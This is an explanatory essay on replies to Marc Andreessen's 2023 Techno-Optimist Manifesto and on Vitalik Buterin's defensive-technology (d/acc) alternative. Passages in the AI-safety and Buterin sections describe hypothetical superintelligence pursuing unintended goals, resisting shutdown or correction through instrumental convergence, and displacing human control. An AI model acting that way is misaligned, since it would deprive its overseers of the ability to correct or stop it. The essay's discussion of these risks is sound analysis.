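# Responses to the Techno-Optimist Manifesto, including Vitalik Buterin's d/acc essay

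## What Andreessen's manifesto claimed in October 2023

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* is an essay of about 5,200 words that the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published in his newsletter and on his firm's website on October 16, 2023. He calls for faster technological growth through free markets and lists several kinds of worry about technology as enemy ideas. Techno-optimism in the broad sense is the view that technological progress makes human life better on the whole and that people should pursue it energetically. Some people who hold that view objected to Andreessen's version. Journalists, economists, ethicists and AI safety writers responded within weeks, and in November Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, set out his own version, which favors defensive technology.

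### Andreessen and his essay of June 2023

Andreessen became known in the 1990s as co-author of Mosaic, the first web browser to show pictures and text on the same page, and as co-founder of Netscape, which sold an early commercial browser. In 2009 he and Ben Horowitz founded Andreessen Horowitz, usually written a16z. It is a venture capital firm, which means it buys stakes in young companies and earns most of its money from the few that become very large. According to a16z's *Who We Are*, the firm invests in AI, health care, cryptocurrency, financial technology, games, infrastructure, consumer and business products, and "American dynamism", its label for companies that serve the national interest, including defense contractors. It managed over $100 billion as of April 2026. In *Why Are We Here?*, Horowitz (2026) put its latest fundraising round at more than $15 billion, over 18 percent of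 the venture capital allocated in the United States in 2025. The manifesto is still part of how the firm presents itself. A line from it closes the *Who We Are* page, and on January 1, 2026 the firm reissued *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), a podcast in which the two founders take listeners' questions about the essay.

In June 2023, four months before the manifesto, Andreessen published a longer piece about AI alone, *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). Shin (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* that Andreessen wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" over AI had reached Washington. In the essay, he argues for claims that he simply asserts in the manifesto.

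Andreessen lists five fears about AI: that it might kill everyone, wreck society with harmful output, take all the jobs, concentrate wealth in a few hands, or help bad people do bad things. He rejects all but the last. He calls the idea that AI might decide to exterminate humanity "a profound category error". AI, he argues, is math and code that people build, own and control. It has no goals because it is not alive, he says, and it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He asks those who disagree for a testable hypothesis and an explanation of how anyone would know the danger was near.

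Andreessen takes the misuse of AI seriously. He concedes that criminals, terrorists and hostile governments will all find AI useful, but argues that a ban would be hopeless because anyone can learn to build AI from free courses and open-source code. He recommends enforcing existing criminal law and using AI for defense: protecting computer networks, guarding against biological attack, and using cryptographic signatures so that people can prove that they, or their videos, are real.

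Much of the rest concerns motives. Andreessen borrows an economists' story about Prohibition, in which sincere "Baptists" campaigned against alcohol and "Bootleggers" got rich from the ban. In AI, he argues, the Baptists believe in the danger, while the Bootleggers are company chiefs who would profit from rules that shut out startups and open-source rivals, along with people whose salaries depend on spreading alarm. Andreessen has a financial interest on the other side, which he acknowledges at the end by saying that he and his firm are "thrilled to back" as many AI engineers as they can. He thinks the greatest risk is that China achieves global dominance in AI before the West does, so he calls developing AI "a moral obligation" and concludes that companies should build as fast as they can.

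### From growth to the techno-capital machine

Only nine short paragraphs of the manifesto are about AI. They depend on a general argument about growth, which comes first and is much longer.

Andreessen starts from the claim that "everything good is downstream of growth". A society that stops growing, he writes, fights over what it already has, then decays and dies. He names three sources of growth: more people, greater use of natural resources, and better technology. Because populations in developed countries are shrinking and resource use runs into physical and political limits, he concludes that only technology can sustain growth forever. By technology he means new knowledge and new tools, and he measures its progress as economists do, by productivity, or how much people can produce from given inputs. He then makes a stronger claim, that more technology can solve every material problem,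 including those technology created. His support is a list of examples: hunger led to the Green Revolution (the high-yield crops and farming methods of the mid-twentieth century), pandemics to vaccines, and heat to air conditioning.

Andreessen wants markets rather than central planners to direct the economy. His main authority is the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of buyers and sellers. Prices gather that knowledge in a way that a central planner cannot, and competition pushes entrepreneurs to supply what people want and lack.

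Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovators keep about 2 percent of the value they create. The other 98 percent goes to everyone else, so Andreessen calls innovation in a market philanthropic "by a 50:1 ratio". He argues that workers gain too, because machines raise what each worker adds to output, and pay rises with it. He also thinks the supply of jobs is unlimited because human wants are. He opposes a universal basic income, which he thinks would turn people into "zoo animals". But he also writes that profits and a welfare system for the vulnerable go together, because markets create the wealth that funds it.

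Andreessen calls the combination of technology and markets the techno-capital machine, a phrase he credits to the English philosopher Nick Land. In his account, new technology lowers prices, lower prices leave people with money to spend, and their spending gives entrepreneurs a reason to invent more technology. This loop runs on intelligence and energy, or "ideas, and the power to make them real".

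Andreessen wants to join intelligence and energy in a feedback loop and "drive them both to infinity". He says little about the mechanism. Presumably better minds and machines find cheaper ways to generate power, and cheap power then runs more machines. He wants the energy to come from nuclear fission now and fusion later, and he wants everyone in the world to reach the consumption of rich countries and then a thousand times that. He imagines physical goods eventually becoming "as cheap as pencils" and the population passing 50 billion, with settlements on other planets. *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ says the myth of Frankenstein...* (Hagy, 2023) noted his earlier estimate that AI able to do anything humans can might lift American economic growth to 100 percent a year, against 2.1 percent at the time.

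He denies that any of this is utopian. He takes people as they are, he writes, and expects change to come at the margin.

Andreessen cites the inventor Ray Kurzweil's "Law of Accelerating Returns", according to which technological advances feed on themselves and so arrive faster and faster. He calls for accelerationism, "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development", to make sure that the law holds. This implies that people can help or hinder the upward spiral, and his criticism of those who slow it depends on that.

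Accelerationism already had an online following by then. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that began in 2022 and wants companies to develop technology, including AI, as fast as possible. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement for doing the most good with limited means, many of whose members worry about extinction from AI. Andreessen had put "e/acc" in his social media profile, and the day after his essay came out, Meyer (2023) called it effective-accelerationist in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. In the essay, Andreessen uses the term "accelerationism" but not "effective accelerationism". He also leaves out the movement's stranger doctrine, drawn from thermodynamics, that life serves the universe's tendency toward entropy and so should use ever more energy.

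### The claim that slowing AI is a form of killing

In the manifesto's "Intelligence" section, Andreessen describes AI as a universal problem solver and says that it can save lives "if we let it". He says medicine is in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together. He expects AI to fix many causes of death, including car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. Critics most often quoted the passage in which he says that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that it is "a form of murder" to let people die by stopping the creation of an AI that could have saved them.

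Written out as an argument, it needs four premises:

1. AI can prevent deaths that people cannot otherwise prevent.
2. Slowing AI postpones this help, and people die in the meantime.
3. Whoever knowingly blocks the means of saving a life is guilty in much the same way as someone who takes one.
4. The lives lost to delay outnumber the lives put at risk by speed.

The conclusion is that slowing AI is a form of murder.

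Andreessen states that AI can save lives and that people will die if it is delayed. By calling those deaths "murder", he assumes that obstructing a rescue amounts to killing. His argument depends on how the deaths caused by delay compare with those caused by speed, but the passage doesn't compare them. Patients die while a new drug goes through trials, but this alone does not show that the trials are wrong, because untested drugs also kill people and could kill more.

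A little notation makes the dependence plain. Suppose that AI, once it arrives, will save *r* lives a year, and that a slower pace puts off its arrival by *t* years. The delay then costs *r* × *t* lives. Suppose also that the slower pace lowers the probability of a catastrophe by Δ*p*, and that the catastrophe would kill *N* people. Slowing down costs lives on balance only if

*r* × *t* > Δ*p* × *N*.

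Andreessen gives no figure for any of these quantities. If the catastrophe is human extinction, *N* is about eight billion, and each percentage point in Δ*p* represents 80 million lives in expectation. The result therefore depends heavily on whether Δ*p* is zero or merely small. If it is zero, the right-hand side is zero and even a short delay causes a net loss of life, which is how Andreessen can write "any deceleration" without estimating any numbers.

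The June essay gives the grounds for setting it at zero. It argues that AI cannot have goals and so cannot turn on people, which means that caution cannot make them safer from that. This argument rests on what AI is, not on evidence about how AI systems behave. On misuse, Andreessen grants that AI will help people who mean harm, but he predicts that if the effort now going into bans went into defense, a world full of AI would be "much safer" than the present one. He gives examples of defensive uses but does not estimate whether defenders would keep up with attackers.

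The danger his opponents have in mind usually involves superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds humans in nearly all mental work. They fear that such a system might pursue aims its makers never intended, and that nobody could stop it. They call this an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Andreessen doesn't use the word "superintelligence" in either essay. He comes closest in the manifesto, where he foresees "an intelligence takeoff that will expand our capabilities", which assumes that the new capabilities will belong to people. He also writes, "All the machines work for us," and says that humans will always be the masters of technology. Many of the replies attack his assumption that people will stay in control.

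### The enemies and the patron saints

Under the heading "The Enemy", Andreessen writes that society has suffered a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and against life for six decades, and he lists twelve names the campaign has used. The first is existential risk, which the manifesto mentions nowhere else. Others include sustainability, social responsibility, stakeholder capitalism, tech ethics, risk management, de-growth, and "trust and safety", the usual name for the teams at online platforms that deal with abuse, fraud and illegal content. The list does not mention AI safety by name.

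Andreessen's June essay helps explain why trust and safety appears in the manifesto. He had seen the fights over social media moderation up close, and he concluded that any system for restricting speech, however narrow at first, grows without end. He saw "AI alignment" as the same kind of restriction under a new name, an attempt by a small coastal elite to decide what AI may say. Researchers, however, mostly use "alignment" to mean getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend.

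Andreessen particularly objects to the precautionary principle, which asks people to hold off on actions whose harms they do not yet understand. He writes that it was meant to stop civilian nuclear power and would have prevented nearly all progress since humans tamed fire. As with AI, he puts the burden of proof on those who want to wait.

Andreessen says that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, though he later adds monopolies, cartels, bureaucracy, corroded institutions and the "ivory tower" of credentialed experts. He claims that many of the ideas derive from Communism. He says that the people who hold them suffer from *ressentiment*, Nietzsche's word for bitterness that passes itself off as morality, and he invites them to join his side.

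The manifesto ends with a list of 56 "patron saints" for the reader to study, which it offers in place of footnotes. Economists dominate the list, from Adam Smith and David Ricardo to Hayek, Milton Friedman and Nordhaus. It also includes the physicist Richard Feynman, Andy Warhol, and John Galt, the hero of Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*.

One was Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Italian poet who wrote the Futurist manifesto of 1909 and helped write the Fascist one ten years later. Andreessen paraphrases him in the body of the essay, crediting only "a manifesto of a different time and place". Marinetti demanded that poetry be a violent assault on unknown forces, and Andreessen demands the same of technology. The Futurist text also glorified war and called for the destruction of museums and libraries. VentureBeat that week quoted the technologist Tom Coates, who was horrified that Andreessen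 had drawn on it.

The list also includes Nick Land, the best-known theorist of accelerationism and a leading figure in the "Dark Enlightenment", a current of thought hostile to democracy. Land expects capitalism and intelligent machines to dissolve the human species. Andreessen borrows Land's phrase "techno-capital machine" but reverses its meaning, calling the machine perhaps "the most pro-human thing there is". The list opens with two pseudonymous accounts, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, whose owners had helped to launch e/acc in a newsletter in May 2022. In December 2023, *Forbes* identified the owner of @BasedBeffJezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

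## The first replies from journalists, economists, ethicists and AI safety writers

Few of the people who replied to Andreessen in the autumn of 2023 denied that technology has improved human life. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) described most of the essay as a statement of his faith in technology and dislike of regulation, and said he "jumps the shark" only near the end.

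At a conference the next day, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that a basic income would not be enough, that nobody can settle the safety of AI in a laboratory, and that humanity needs abundant intelligence and energy. Jones (2023), in *Silicon Valley rushes to save the case for techno-optimism*, noted that Altman's remarks often differed little in substance from Andreessen's but caused far less outcry. Tone may explain some of the difference in reaction, since Altman had not called anyone an enemy or spoken of murder. Jones still thought the two men differed in more than style, because Andreessen's optimism left no room for doubt or debate.

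### Old ideas and a political program

Dave Karpf, who was working on a history of predictions about the digital future, thought the establishment had agreed with Andreessen for thirty years, although Andreessen writes as though he were challenging its pessimism. In *Why can't our tech billionaires learn anything new?* (2023), Karpf traced the argument to the early days of *WIRED* magazine, whose co-founder Louis Rossetto used to insist that the media and the government were scaring people away from the internet. Karpf wrote that optimists of the 1990s had some excuse, because the Cold War had just ended and the commercial internet was so young that people could judge it only by its potential. By 2023 they could judge it by its record. The optimists had promised that technology would solve environmental problems and that growth would lift everyone, but Karpf saw a worsening climate and the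 largest wealth gap since the 1920s. He called their optimism a shield because it encourages the public to judge technology's leaders by their ambitions instead of their results.

Karpf is convincing about where the ideas came from, but less so when he blames them for the state of the world. Inequality and climate change have many causes, and he grants that clean technology has recently made real progress.

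In his *New York Times* column *The Reactionary Futurism of Marc Andreessen*, Ezra Klein (2023) agreed that regulators had been too hard on nuclear power, but pointed out that it had struggled in countries with very different rules. His best evidence was what he saw as stunning advances in solar, wind and batteries, delivered by public policy. He asked why Andreessen ignored them, and guessed it was because their success makes heroes of Andreessen's villains. Klein called the manifesto "reactionary futurism" because it joins a reactionary's disgust with modern society to a futurist's hopes for tomorrow. He conceded that the left undervalues individual achievement. But he called trust "the most essential technology of all" and predicted that contempt for so much of society would turn people against growth.

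That same week, California ordered the driverless-car company Cruise to stop operating after one of its cars hit a pedestrian and dragged the person about 20 feet. Officials said that the company had misrepresented the accident. By Andreessen's reasoning, the order seems wrong if driverless cars prevent deaths, because more people die when the cars are delayed. By Klein's reasoning, taking no action might have delayed the cars for longer, because fewer people would have agreed to share the road with them.

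Andreessen calls techno-optimism a material philosophy, not a political one. Meyer found this implausible because how a society progresses is a political matter. Elizabeth Spiers, also in the *New York Times*, connected the manifesto with neoreaction (Nick Land's Dark Enlightenment) and its hope for rule by a technically gifted elite. The Conversation likewise argued that Andreessen was making a case for technocracy despite his professed belief in democracy. His own politics shifted in this period. According to the encyclopedia article *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he had supported the Democrats but grew disillusioned with the Biden administration over antitrust law, cryptocurrency regulation and a proposed minimum tax on billionaires, and moved toward Donald Trump's campaign. None of this shows that Andreessen's claims about growth are false, but it does support Meyer's point that people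 cannot decide how to pursue growth without politics.

Critics on the left and the right called the manifesto a profession of faith. In *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*, Farrell (2023) counted 113 uses of "we believe" and called it an apostolic credo for a religion of progress. *The Rise of the Right-Wing Progressives*, a critique from the right, called it "a statement of faith in Progress" in which growth is the ultimate good.

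### Speed and direction

Karpf's broadest objection was to the word "accelerate". He argued that Andreessen treats technology as something people can only speed up or slow down, when they also affect its direction. If the biggest profits in AI come from military contracts, companies will build different systems than if the profits come from laboratory science. A government can require audits for biased data before its agencies adopt a system. It can also spend heavily on chip manufacturing, which would speed AI up, while protecting copyright and patients' privacy and testing for existential risk.

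This weakens the argument that slowing AI is murder, in which every restraint counts as a delay. In the notation used earlier, a safeguard that lowers the probability of catastrophe without postponing AI has a positive Δ*p* and a *t* of zero, so it saves lives and loses none to delay. It is unclear how many such safeguards exist. Audits and tests usually take some time, and Karpf did not estimate how much.

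Karpf called his own position technological pragmatism. A pragmatist asks how a technology works, how existing money and power will shape its use, and who can change that. He thought the trust and safety staff on Andreessen's list of enemies were pragmatists whom Andreessen had mistaken for pessimists.

### Who gains

Andreessen argues that the gains from innovation go mostly to the public. TechCrunch asked in the headline of its reply when he had last talked to a poor person. 404 Media found the libertarian argument familiar and attributed its timing to the new political fight over AI. Lucas Ropek, writing for Gizmodo, called the manifesto "a big apology for unrestrained capitalism." He saw no evidence that rising productivity raises wages, and plenty of evidence from the United States that it does not. He pointed out that the Pentagon and state-funded universities had mostly created the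 internet on which Andreessen made his fortune. He also thought techno-optimism made more sense as marketing, since every Silicon Valley boom has come with utopian talk, and this one came as companies were looking for buyers for their AI products.

James Pethokoukis, a policy writer who had published a techno-optimist book two weeks before the manifesto, answered TechCrunch, Gizmodo and the *Financial Times* in one article, *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics* (2023). He accused them of misunderstanding why nearly everyone used to be poor and why that has changed. He wrote that a country cannot grow forever by adding machines or workers, because each addition eventually yields less than the one before. Long-run growth therefore depends on better technology, which raises incomes by raising productivity. He called this textbook economics and cited Paul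 Krugman, a liberal, in support.

Pethokoukis and Ropek were partly answering different questions. Pethokoukis explained why average income rises over centuries, and few economists would disagree with him. Ropek asked who had received the gains recently. American pay and productivity rose together for decades after the Second World War, so Ropek goes too far in claiming there is no evidence of a link. But the typical worker's pay has since lagged behind productivity, so the link is looser than Pethokoukis's promise of "higher incomes for everyone" implies. They hardly differ on public research, as Pethokoukis wants government to fund the exploratory work that businesses tend not to do.

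Other defenders took the hostility as a good sign. *Trolling the Intelligentsia with Optimism*, published by the CGO, a pro-market think tank, quoted the socialist editor Nathan J. Robinson's claim that the powerful have always used optimism to advance their interests. It replied that such anger showed the manifesto "working as intended". This may be right about the manifesto's effect, but it does not answer Robinson, because it counts any hostile reply as a success, whatever the reply argues.

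### Friends who wanted amendments

Buterin sorted the earlier responses in the first paragraph of *My techno-optimism* (2023). He put Noah Smith, Robin Hanson and Joshua Gans, all trained economists, on the more positive side.

Smith (2023) had endorsed the manifesto and wanted to say precisely what he was endorsing. In *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, he separated "positive" optimism, about how much useful technology remains to be found, from "normative" optimism, about whether it will do people good. For instance, he expected great advances in drones but also expected armies to be their main users. He divided each kind of optimism into a passive and an active form.

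| | Passive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive** | Discovery will continue whatever people do | Discovery will continue if people choose the right policies |
| **Normative** | New technology will improve life whatever people do | New technology will improve life if people choose the right policies |

Smith holds both active views. By Karpf's definition that makes him a pragmatist, since Karpf did not care whether pragmatists were hopeful or gloomy.

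Smith's most interesting amendment concerns the small share of an invention's value that innovators keep, which Andreessen takes as proof of their generosity and Smith takes as a reason to expect too little innovation. If an invention would be worth $50 million to the world and cost $2 million to develop, an inventor who keeps Nordhaus's 2 percent would receive only $1 million. The inventor would lose money and so would not develop it, and the world would forgo a net gain of $48 million. Economists call a benefit to people who did not pay for it a positive externality, and the usual remedies for the resulting underinvestment are patents, tax credits and public research money. Smith therefore wants the state's help, and he also defends two other enemies on Andreessen's list, bureaucracy and monopoly. He argues that a competent bureaucracy could approve clean-energy projects faster than courts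 do now, and that monopolies such as Bell Labs' parent company could afford research that competitive firms could not.

Smith defends sustainability with a fable. A small band of people live on fruit and leave the seeds, which grow into new trees. Then somebody learns to cook the seeds. Everyone eats better until the old trees die and there are no young ones. The band could give up cooking, but Smith prefers that they learn to plant orchards, so that they can eat some seeds and sow the rest. This is close to Andreessen's view that technology solves the problems it creates, but Smith adds the condition that somebody must notice the problem in time.

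Gans shares Andreessen's love of technology and markets but sees a paradox in asking everyone to become a techno-optimist. Gans argues that inventors make progress because they are dissatisfied with what exists. The internet had existed for decades before Andreessen's web browser made it easy to use, and somebody first had to take users' frustration seriously. A society of only techno-optimists might therefore improve its tools more slowly. Gans also dislikes the manifesto's use of the word "lies" for what he regards as other people's opinions.

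Hanson mostly agreed with Andreessen and Pethokoukis but thought both had failed to inspire. Pethokoukis divides people into "Up Wing", who embrace growth and calculated risk, and "Down Wing", who accept limits. Hanson objected that people on the Down Wing would not recognize themselves in this description. He would rather have people argue about how to learn what policies do, whether through experiments, statistical models or betting markets, than about which side to support.

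Conservatives were divided over the manifesto. Levin (2024), in *For Whom Shall We Build?*, appreciated much in Andreessen's rejection of despair and passivity, and thought he mostly resisted utopian temptations. Asparouhova (2024), in *Tech Strikes Back*, defended accelerationism as an "overdue corrective" to years of gloom in Silicon Valley. This account of gloom and Karpf's view that optimists were in charge everywhere may both be right, though they seem to contradict each other, because investors can stay hopeful while the people around them lose heart.

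*The False Promise of the Techno-Optimist*, published in the conservative Claremont Institute's The American Mind, was harsher. It complains that Andreessen never specifies what he means by technology. He links the word to new knowledge and tools, but a definition that broad also covers nuclear missiles and addictive apps, which he doesn't address. The essay grants that washing machines and the internet have freed people's time but doubts that they have left people more fulfilled. Like Gizmodo, it credits government research with the internet, and also with the microchip, satellites and nuclear power. It recommends being a "Techno-Skeptic", who values technology as a means and not as the highest good.

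### The charge that both sides share one ideology

Most of these critics saw Andreessen as an opponent of the people who fear extinction from AI. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for research on the harms of existing AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres group the two sides together under the name TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) argues that these movements overlap in membership and funding and descend in part from twentieth-century eugenics. In Gebru and Torres's view, accelerationists and those who fear extinction both want a future of superhuman intelligence and vast populations in space, and disagree mainly about how risky it is to get there. The paper argues that both groups therefore encourage companies to try to build a machine that can do everything,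 which engineers cannot test properly because it has no defined purpose. Gebru and Torres want companies to build systems for specific tasks instead.

Andreessen's hopes for 50 billion people and settlements on other planets fit the description well. Doctorow (2023), in *The real AI fight*, also placed accelerationists and effective altruists on one side. He wrote that they agreed about "something genuinely stupid", that companies could turn programs that predict the next word into a superhuman mind by adding data and computing power.

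People who work on AI safety answer that the origin of an idea does not show whether it is true. People can object to being killed by AI whatever they think about space settlement, and some researchers with no ties to these movements share the worry. The two camps also want opposite policies on how fast to go, the question Andreessen raised. History does support Gebru and Torres in one respect, because people who feared extinction from AI helped found several of the companies now racing to build it.

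Doctorow's version depends on the prediction that AI will never outthink people. If that were true, accelerationists and worriers would both be wasting everyone's time, but progress since 2023 has made the prediction much harder to defend. The case for narrower systems doesn't depend on it, and is arguably stronger if general systems turn out to be powerful.

### Whether technology's record covers AI

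Many AI safety writers are techno-optimists about nearly everything except AI. They accept that vaccines, fertilizer and electricity were worth having, but deny that this record proves the same of a technology that could outthink people. Jones quoted a mild version of this view from Gary Marcus, a founder of two AI companies, who said that people can be optimistic about the long term without ignoring the risks, and that reaching the good outcomes requires working on those risks.

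Technology has done great good on the whole, but this does not imply that each technology has. Leaded gasoline is a counterexample. Andreessen can reply with the better argument that people found out the lead was harmful and removed it, and that the record he relies on is one of correcting mistakes.

But correction has depended on enough people surviving each mistake to learn from it, and on the technology not resisting change. The fear about superintelligence is that both conditions would fail at once. There is also a selection effect, because survivors would look back on a record without extinction whether the risk had been small or fairly large.

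Even taken at face value, humanity's record of surviving new technologies does not reduce the risk of extinction to zero. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has not yet happened, gives a probability of 1/(*n* + 2) for the next trial after *n* trials without the event. If humanity has introduced 1,000 major technologies without dying out, the rule gives about a 0.1 percent chance of extinction from the next one. With eight billion people alive, that is roughly eight million expected deaths. Slowing down might prevent many of them or none, but the record alone does not rule out a benefit.

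A sympathizer of Andreessen's would say that this proves too much, since the same calculation would count against a new kind of bicycle. The objection is fair, so the safety side needs reasons specific to AI. Its main reason is that a superintelligence could stop people from correcting it, which a bicycle can't do. Andreessen's answer in June 2023 was that AI has no goals because it is not alive. But safety depends on whether a system acts as if it had a goal, and a chess program does this without being alive. It steers toward checkmate and adapts to whatever its opponent does.

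Smith is optimistic about technology because it gives humanity more choices, and he says inventors who refuse to build lack faith in society's ability to choose. He named AI among his examples. The argument works for surveillance cameras, which the United States and China have used very differently. But it depends on society still being able to choose after the invention arrives, which is disputed for superintelligence.

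The safety writers' argument removes one reason for thinking that AI cannot be disastrous, but it does not show that AI will be. That question has to be settled by evidence about how AI systems behave. Andreessen reasonably asks for a testable hypothesis, but the same request applies equally to his own claim that people will always be in control.

### Crawford's alternative and Andreessen's answers

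Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute to study and promote progress, wrote the longest alternative from within the pro-technology camp, *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, which he serialized from 2024 to 2025. Crawford agrees with Andreessen that growth has been a great good and has no natural limit. But he judges progress by whether it helps people live better and gives them more control over their lives, so he can call a technology a mistake without giving up on technology. He prefers "solutionism" to optimism, which can mean denying that a problem is real, and to pessimism, which can mean denying that anyone can solve it. He regards safety as an achievement of progress, and therefore as work for engineers as well as regulators.

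Andreessen has mostly answered critics in friendly interviews. He discussed his June essay on Aarthi and Sriram's podcast, in the episode *Marc Andreessen on AI saving us all*, where he responded to critiques and talked about the thought experiment of an AI that destroys the world by making as many paperclips as it can. *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a written rebuttal of the same essay and that Andreessen blocked him on Twitter.

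New replies to the manifesto were still appearing in 2026. In *Superhuman Fantasies*, Low (2026) drew on Nietzsche to criticize the techno-optimists who quote him, and observed that Andreessen's text does not focus on policy, although accelerationism implies deregulating AI, nuclear power and nanotechnology. In an interview that a16z released in June 2026, Andreessen still attributed fears about AI to a misunderstanding of how innovation works.

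## Buterin's essay of November 2023 and the case for defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, published *My techno-optimism* on November 27, 2023, six weeks after Andreessen's manifesto and days after OpenAI's board fired and then reinstated Sam Altman. Ethereum is a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together so that no single company controls it.

### What Buterin accepts and what he corrects

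Buterin calls the cost of even ten years' delay in technology "incredibly high". His main evidence is a chart of life expectancy over the past century, in which the long-term rise is much larger than the dips from the two world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward. He thinks American drug regulators are far too cautious, and complains that bioethicists mourn 20 deaths in a failed experiment while overlooking 200,000 from a delayed treatment. He therefore accepts the part of Andreessen's argument that says people die when technology is delayed.

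Buterin agrees with the manifesto that one generation of technology often fixes what the previous one broke. London's air is far cleaner than it was during the Great Smog of 1952, and the ozone layer is recovering. But he credits people's deliberate efforts, "not an inexorable 'techno-capital machine'". Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals that were destroying ozone, and decades of worry about the climate led engineers, companies and governments to work on solar panels.

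Markets contributed a good deal, since competition among manufacturers drove down the price of solar panels. But subsidies had helped create that market, and few customers would have paid extra for a refrigerator that did not damage the ozone layer.

### Why he treats AI as an exception

Buterin thinks AI may belong in a small class with the origin of life and the rise of humans over other primates, because it is a new kind of mind that could overtake the human one. People who dismiss its dangers usually put it in a much larger class, with the printing press, contraception and the airplane, whose critics turned out to be wrong.

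Buterin's worst fear is extinction. A superintelligence could probably pursue any goal better with more resources and with nobody able to switch it off, a pattern researchers call instrumental convergence. It might therefore have reason to get rid of people even if it had no ill will. In a 2024 interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Buterin put the chance of an outcome that bad at 8 or 9 percent, down from about 10 percent a year earlier. A risk of that size carries great weight in the earlier comparison of delay with catastrophe, so he can regret every year of delay and still want unusual care with AI.

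Buterin also worries about a future in which people survive but decide nothing. He asked for examples of fictional worlds with superintelligence where people would want to live, and the most common answer was Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which humans live comfortably while machines called Minds run everything. Buterin considers those humans pets. He doubts that people could stay in command, because societies that left decisions to the machines would outcompete those that did not. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), countered that computers play chess far better than people, yet people still run the world championship. But unlike chess organizers, who can exclude computers, an army cannot stop its enemy from using them.

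Buterin also fears that technology could remove the limits on tyranny. Old empires could not watch everyone. Some governments now let a protest go ahead, identify the participants from surveillance footage, and punish them quietly afterward. OpenAI served over 100 million customers with 500 employees, and Buterin fears that a ruling group of that size could similarly control a country. Robot soldiers would remove another limit, because human soldiers sometimes refuse orders.

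### Defense as a condition of freedom

Buterin calls his answer d/acc, a play on the accelerationists' e/acc. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential. He starts from the offense-defense balance, which is how hard a given technology makes it to attack compared with protecting oneself. Castle walls shifted the balance toward defense, and cannons shifted it back. Buterin wants people to build technologies that favor defense, and to prefer those that work without a central authority.

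The idea of favoring defensive technology predates Buterin's essay. Effective altruists call it differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, and Oxford researchers had set it out in 2022. Buterin adds the condition that protection should not depend on concentrating power. A government that made everyone wear a camera might prevent many attacks, but he rejects such schemes because a central authority can itself be the source of danger. In a sequel, *d/acc* (2025), he gives Covid as an example. Governments had funded risky virus research that may have started the pandemic, and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne.

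He also argues that free government survives best where attack is hard. People who cannot protect themselves need a protector, and one strong enough to keep attackers out can also rule the people it protects. Buterin thinks Switzerland can leave much of its power to its cantons and settle major questions by referendum because mountains shield it. He contrasts it with the open Eurasian steppes, where he says people had to conquer others to avoid being conquered.

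A few cases don't establish a law, and Afghanistan, which is also mountainous, doesn't fit the pattern. Medieval castles are a harder case for Buterin, since they favored defense but the lords inside them ruled the peasants outside. He says in the sequel that he wants defense like Switzerland's, not feudalism's. His argument therefore needs defenses cheap enough for ordinary people to own, which is why he ties defense to decentralization.

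### The four domains

Buterin divides defensive technology into physical and digital kinds. Physical threats can be large, like missiles, or microscopic, like viruses. Digital threats differ in how easily people can agree on who the attacker is.

Buterin favors resilience over weapons as a defense against large physical threats. Most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains, so a village with its own solar power, food and satellite internet would lose fewer people. Such equipment is also hard to use against anyone. He is wary of military technology because its supporters have to trust that whoever holds it will stay good and dominant.

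Buterin wants early detection of disease, vaccines that people can make locally, and above all clean indoor air. Filters remove viruses from the air and ultraviolet light disables them before other people breathe them in. He has helped pay for research in this area. In 2021 he received a large quantity of a joke cryptocurrency called Shiba Inu and gave much of it to an Indian Covid charity, expecting it to raise $25 million at most. It raised $470 million, and part of that went to a research fund for airborne disease.

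Cyber defense deals with attacks that any reasonable person would recognize as attacks, such as breaking into an account. One of Buterin's favorite tools is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing anything else. For example, a website's operator could use one to check that visitors are real people. A visitor's phone could turn the digital signature in a passport into a code that is the same every time but that nobody can trace to its owner. The operator could then prevent one person from posing as a thousand without learning anyone's name.

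Info defense is Buterin's term for protection against deception where people disagree about who the attacker is. His model is Community Notes, which lets users of X, formerly Twitter, attach corrections to posts. Other users rate the notes, and an algorithm fits a formula to all the ratings, roughly:

predicted rating = note's helpfulness + rater's friendliness + (note's polarity × rater's polarity)

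The last term is large when the note and the rater lean the same way politically. It accounts for the approval that partisans give their own side, so a note scores high on helpfulness only if people on both sides like it. The method can be slow. During the war in Gaza, some notes appeared a day after a false claim, when readers had already made up their minds.

### The pandemic of 2042

In the sequel, Buterin imagines a virus that might have been five times worse than Covid. By 2042 most buildings filter their air, and people carry testers that beep when the virus is in the room. About 60 percent of people put on a mask when they hear the beep and stay home if they test positive, and two months later the disease is gone.

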